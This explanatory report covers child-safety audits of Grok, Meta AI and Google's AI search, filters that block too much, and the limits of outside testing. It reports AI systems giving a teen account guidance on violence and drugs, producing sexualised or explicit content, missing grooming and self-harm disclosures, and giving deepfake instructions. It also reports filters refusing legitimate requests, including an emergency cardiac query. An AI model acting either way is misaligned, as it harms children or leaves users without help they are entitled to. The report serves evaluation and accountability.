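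Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok in its mobile app, on its website and through its account on X. The testers used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. *Grok and @grok on X* reports that the app asked users for their age and restricted those who said they were under 18, but the website didn't ask. Teenagers restricted in the app could therefore avoid those restrictions by using the website.

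The account on X had looser rules than the app. It reinforced stereotypes more often, mimicked accents and allowed more abuse and conspiracy theories. When a tester using a 14-year-old's account asked about violence or illegal drugs, it gave specific guidance. Its answers could also appear in public, where other users could share them.

However, the app's image generator produced sexualised pictures even in Kids Mode. In long conversations, a red panda character meant for teenagers began to answer in the adult characters' voices and produce explicit content.

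Common Sense Media tested image editing again on 15 January 2026, after X announced its restrictions, and found it still easy to make revealing fakes with a free account. X's block was apparently not yet fully in place that day, so the later tests that found fake nudes are better evidence that the problem lasted.

The published summary describes how the app and X differed but doesn't give failure rates for each, so it supports the claim that X was looser without showing by how much.

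### Meta AI and Google's AI features

Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* covers the assistant on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and in its own app. The testers found that Meta's filter for sexual content was "much better" for teenagers after earlier repairs, though it still let some explicit roleplay through. It also missed a description, with no explicit words, of a teacher grooming a pupil. The assistant sometimes offered no help when a teenager disclosed self-harm. The assessment groups problems from all four places together, so it doesn't show whether one was safer than another. It also predates Meta's parental controls for AI.

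In July 2026 Common Sense Media gave its lowest rating to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Android Authority reports that the testers ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, turned on. One answer referred a child in crisis to a helpline that no longer exists, according to Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids*. Both features also gave instructions for making deepfakes, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

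According to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026), Google objected that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that it could not reproduce many of the results. The first objection matters for estimating how often children see such answers, but less for judging protections for a child in crisis, which must work even if such cases are rare. The second is hard to assess without records of each search, because a tester may have seen an answer that Google couldn't reproduce.

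The missed crisis signs could be a regression from the older search engine's self-harm protections. To confirm this, someone would have to run the same searches without the AI features and compare the help that appears.

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers pose as different kinds of teenager and often repeat prompts. They currently expect a product to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. Researchers and advisers decide the overall rating by judging how likely and serious the harms are, so "Unacceptable" does not correspond to a particular failure rate. The institute that runs the tests is partly funded by companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full control over what it publishes.

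### Filters that block too much

Lan Gao, Oscar Chen, Rachel Lee and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied moderation in generative AI products, including filters that block harmless requests. They read the public policies of 14 tools and analysed more than 1,000 Reddit posts about moderation.

Users generally said the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content. But novelists complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists had problems when they used ambiguous words. Identical requests could get different results. Explanations were often generic, and few of the policies included clear instructions for appealing.

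People who post about moderation are more likely to have had a problem with it, so the study can't show how often filters make these mistakes. It also relies on users' own accounts of what they asked for. But other tests found similar mistakes. Common Sense Media reported that Meta AI refused to help with legitimate questions about friendship and growing up, even though it engaged with hate speech.

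Choi and colleagues measured the trade-off by placing a small model in front of each chatbot to block forbidden requests. The share of correct responses rose to about 97% for plainly forbidden requests and to between 54% and 61% for disguised ones, but fell to between 35% and 38% for permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones. In one of these permitted requests, a user needed the phone number of the emergency cardiac unit because a colleague had collapsed with chest pain.

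### Comparisons with the older product

Most of these audits tested only the new feature, so they can't show a regression. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison so far. It compared the AI summaries with Google's older quoted snippets across 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent 33% of the time, though this doesn't show which was wrong.

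Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. AI Overviews did slightly better by this measure, but they appeared on 84% of the searches, compared with 33% for snippets. In 1,000 such searches, people would see about 750 AI Overviews without a safeguard and about 310 snippets without one. These figures don't establish a regression, because many questions about babies don't need a medical warning and Google had not promised to include one in every snippet. The snippets also came from searches made after AI Overviews launched, so they may differ from the ones Google showed before.

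The Grok and Meta AI assessments compare the AI feature before and after a fix, as does the retest of Copilot after Microsoft fixed its handling of confidential email. These tests show whether a fix worked, but they can't show whether the product was safer before it had AI.

Some groups have tested Instagram's older features. Accountable Tech's 2025 report *Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* describes five test accounts that young people used for two weeks. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five, even though Meta's default controls were on. Five accounts are too few to estimate how many teenagers are affected, but the result shows that testers can't assume the older protections worked.

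Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) lists Meta's promises about contact and sensitive content, then gives the results of its tests. The same format would work well for AI features, with one column for the older product and another for the new one.

Common Sense Media rated the risk from Instagram's recommendations as "High" in *Recommended Content in Instagram* (2024), one level below its later rating for Meta AI. But recommending a harmful video and discussing self-harm with a teenager are different risks, so the lower rating doesn't show that a particular protection used to work.

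### Commitments that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can test some commitments with ordinary accounts, for example by checking whether a blocked user's posts appear in an AI answer. Testing others requires the company's help, as the table shows.

| Commitment | Obstacle | Access that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries leave out pages delisted for a person's name | Outsiders don't know which names and pages to test | A confidential sample for an independent auditor |
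| Upload scans block known child abuse images | Testers can't lawfully collect the images | A harmless picture whose hash the company adds to a test list |
| Confidential email never reaches the model | Customers see the answer but not everything the model received | A record of the model's input for test accounts |
| Age prediction finds teenagers who claim to be adults | Outsiders don't know users' true ages | Error rates for each age group, with an explanation of how the company measured them |
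| The new feature is at least as safe as the old one | The company may have changed or removed the old version | Stored results from before the launch |

Some people can test the small part of these commitments that affects them. Someone whose page Google has delisted can search for their own name, and a company can plant a labelled message in its own mailbox. A researcher could collect results from volunteers, but the volunteers might not represent everyone the commitment protects.

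Outside tests are also slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid triggering the companies' limits and bot detection. At that rate, the 30,000 independent trials needed to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take 25 days, and the company might change the model in the meantime. Approved testers therefore need higher limits, a label identifying the version they are using, and notice when it changes.

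Testers could run a paired test of the current product if they had an account that can turn the AI feature on and off. Common Sense Media (2026) points out that parents and schools can turn off Google's standalone Gemini chatbot but not the AI answers in Search. Google's "Web" filter is not a substitute for such an account because it also removes older features such as snippets.

Companies could also publish results from their own tests. A useful report would state the commitment, the places tested, the date of each test, the number of trials, the failures on both the old and new paths, and the mistaken refusals. The company could keep the exact prompts confidential to prevent people from using them to evade its filters, as long as an independent auditor could inspect them. The DSA already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to some data, but data about posts isn't enough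 to test an AI feature. Researchers also need to send the feature new requests and see which rules the product applied.
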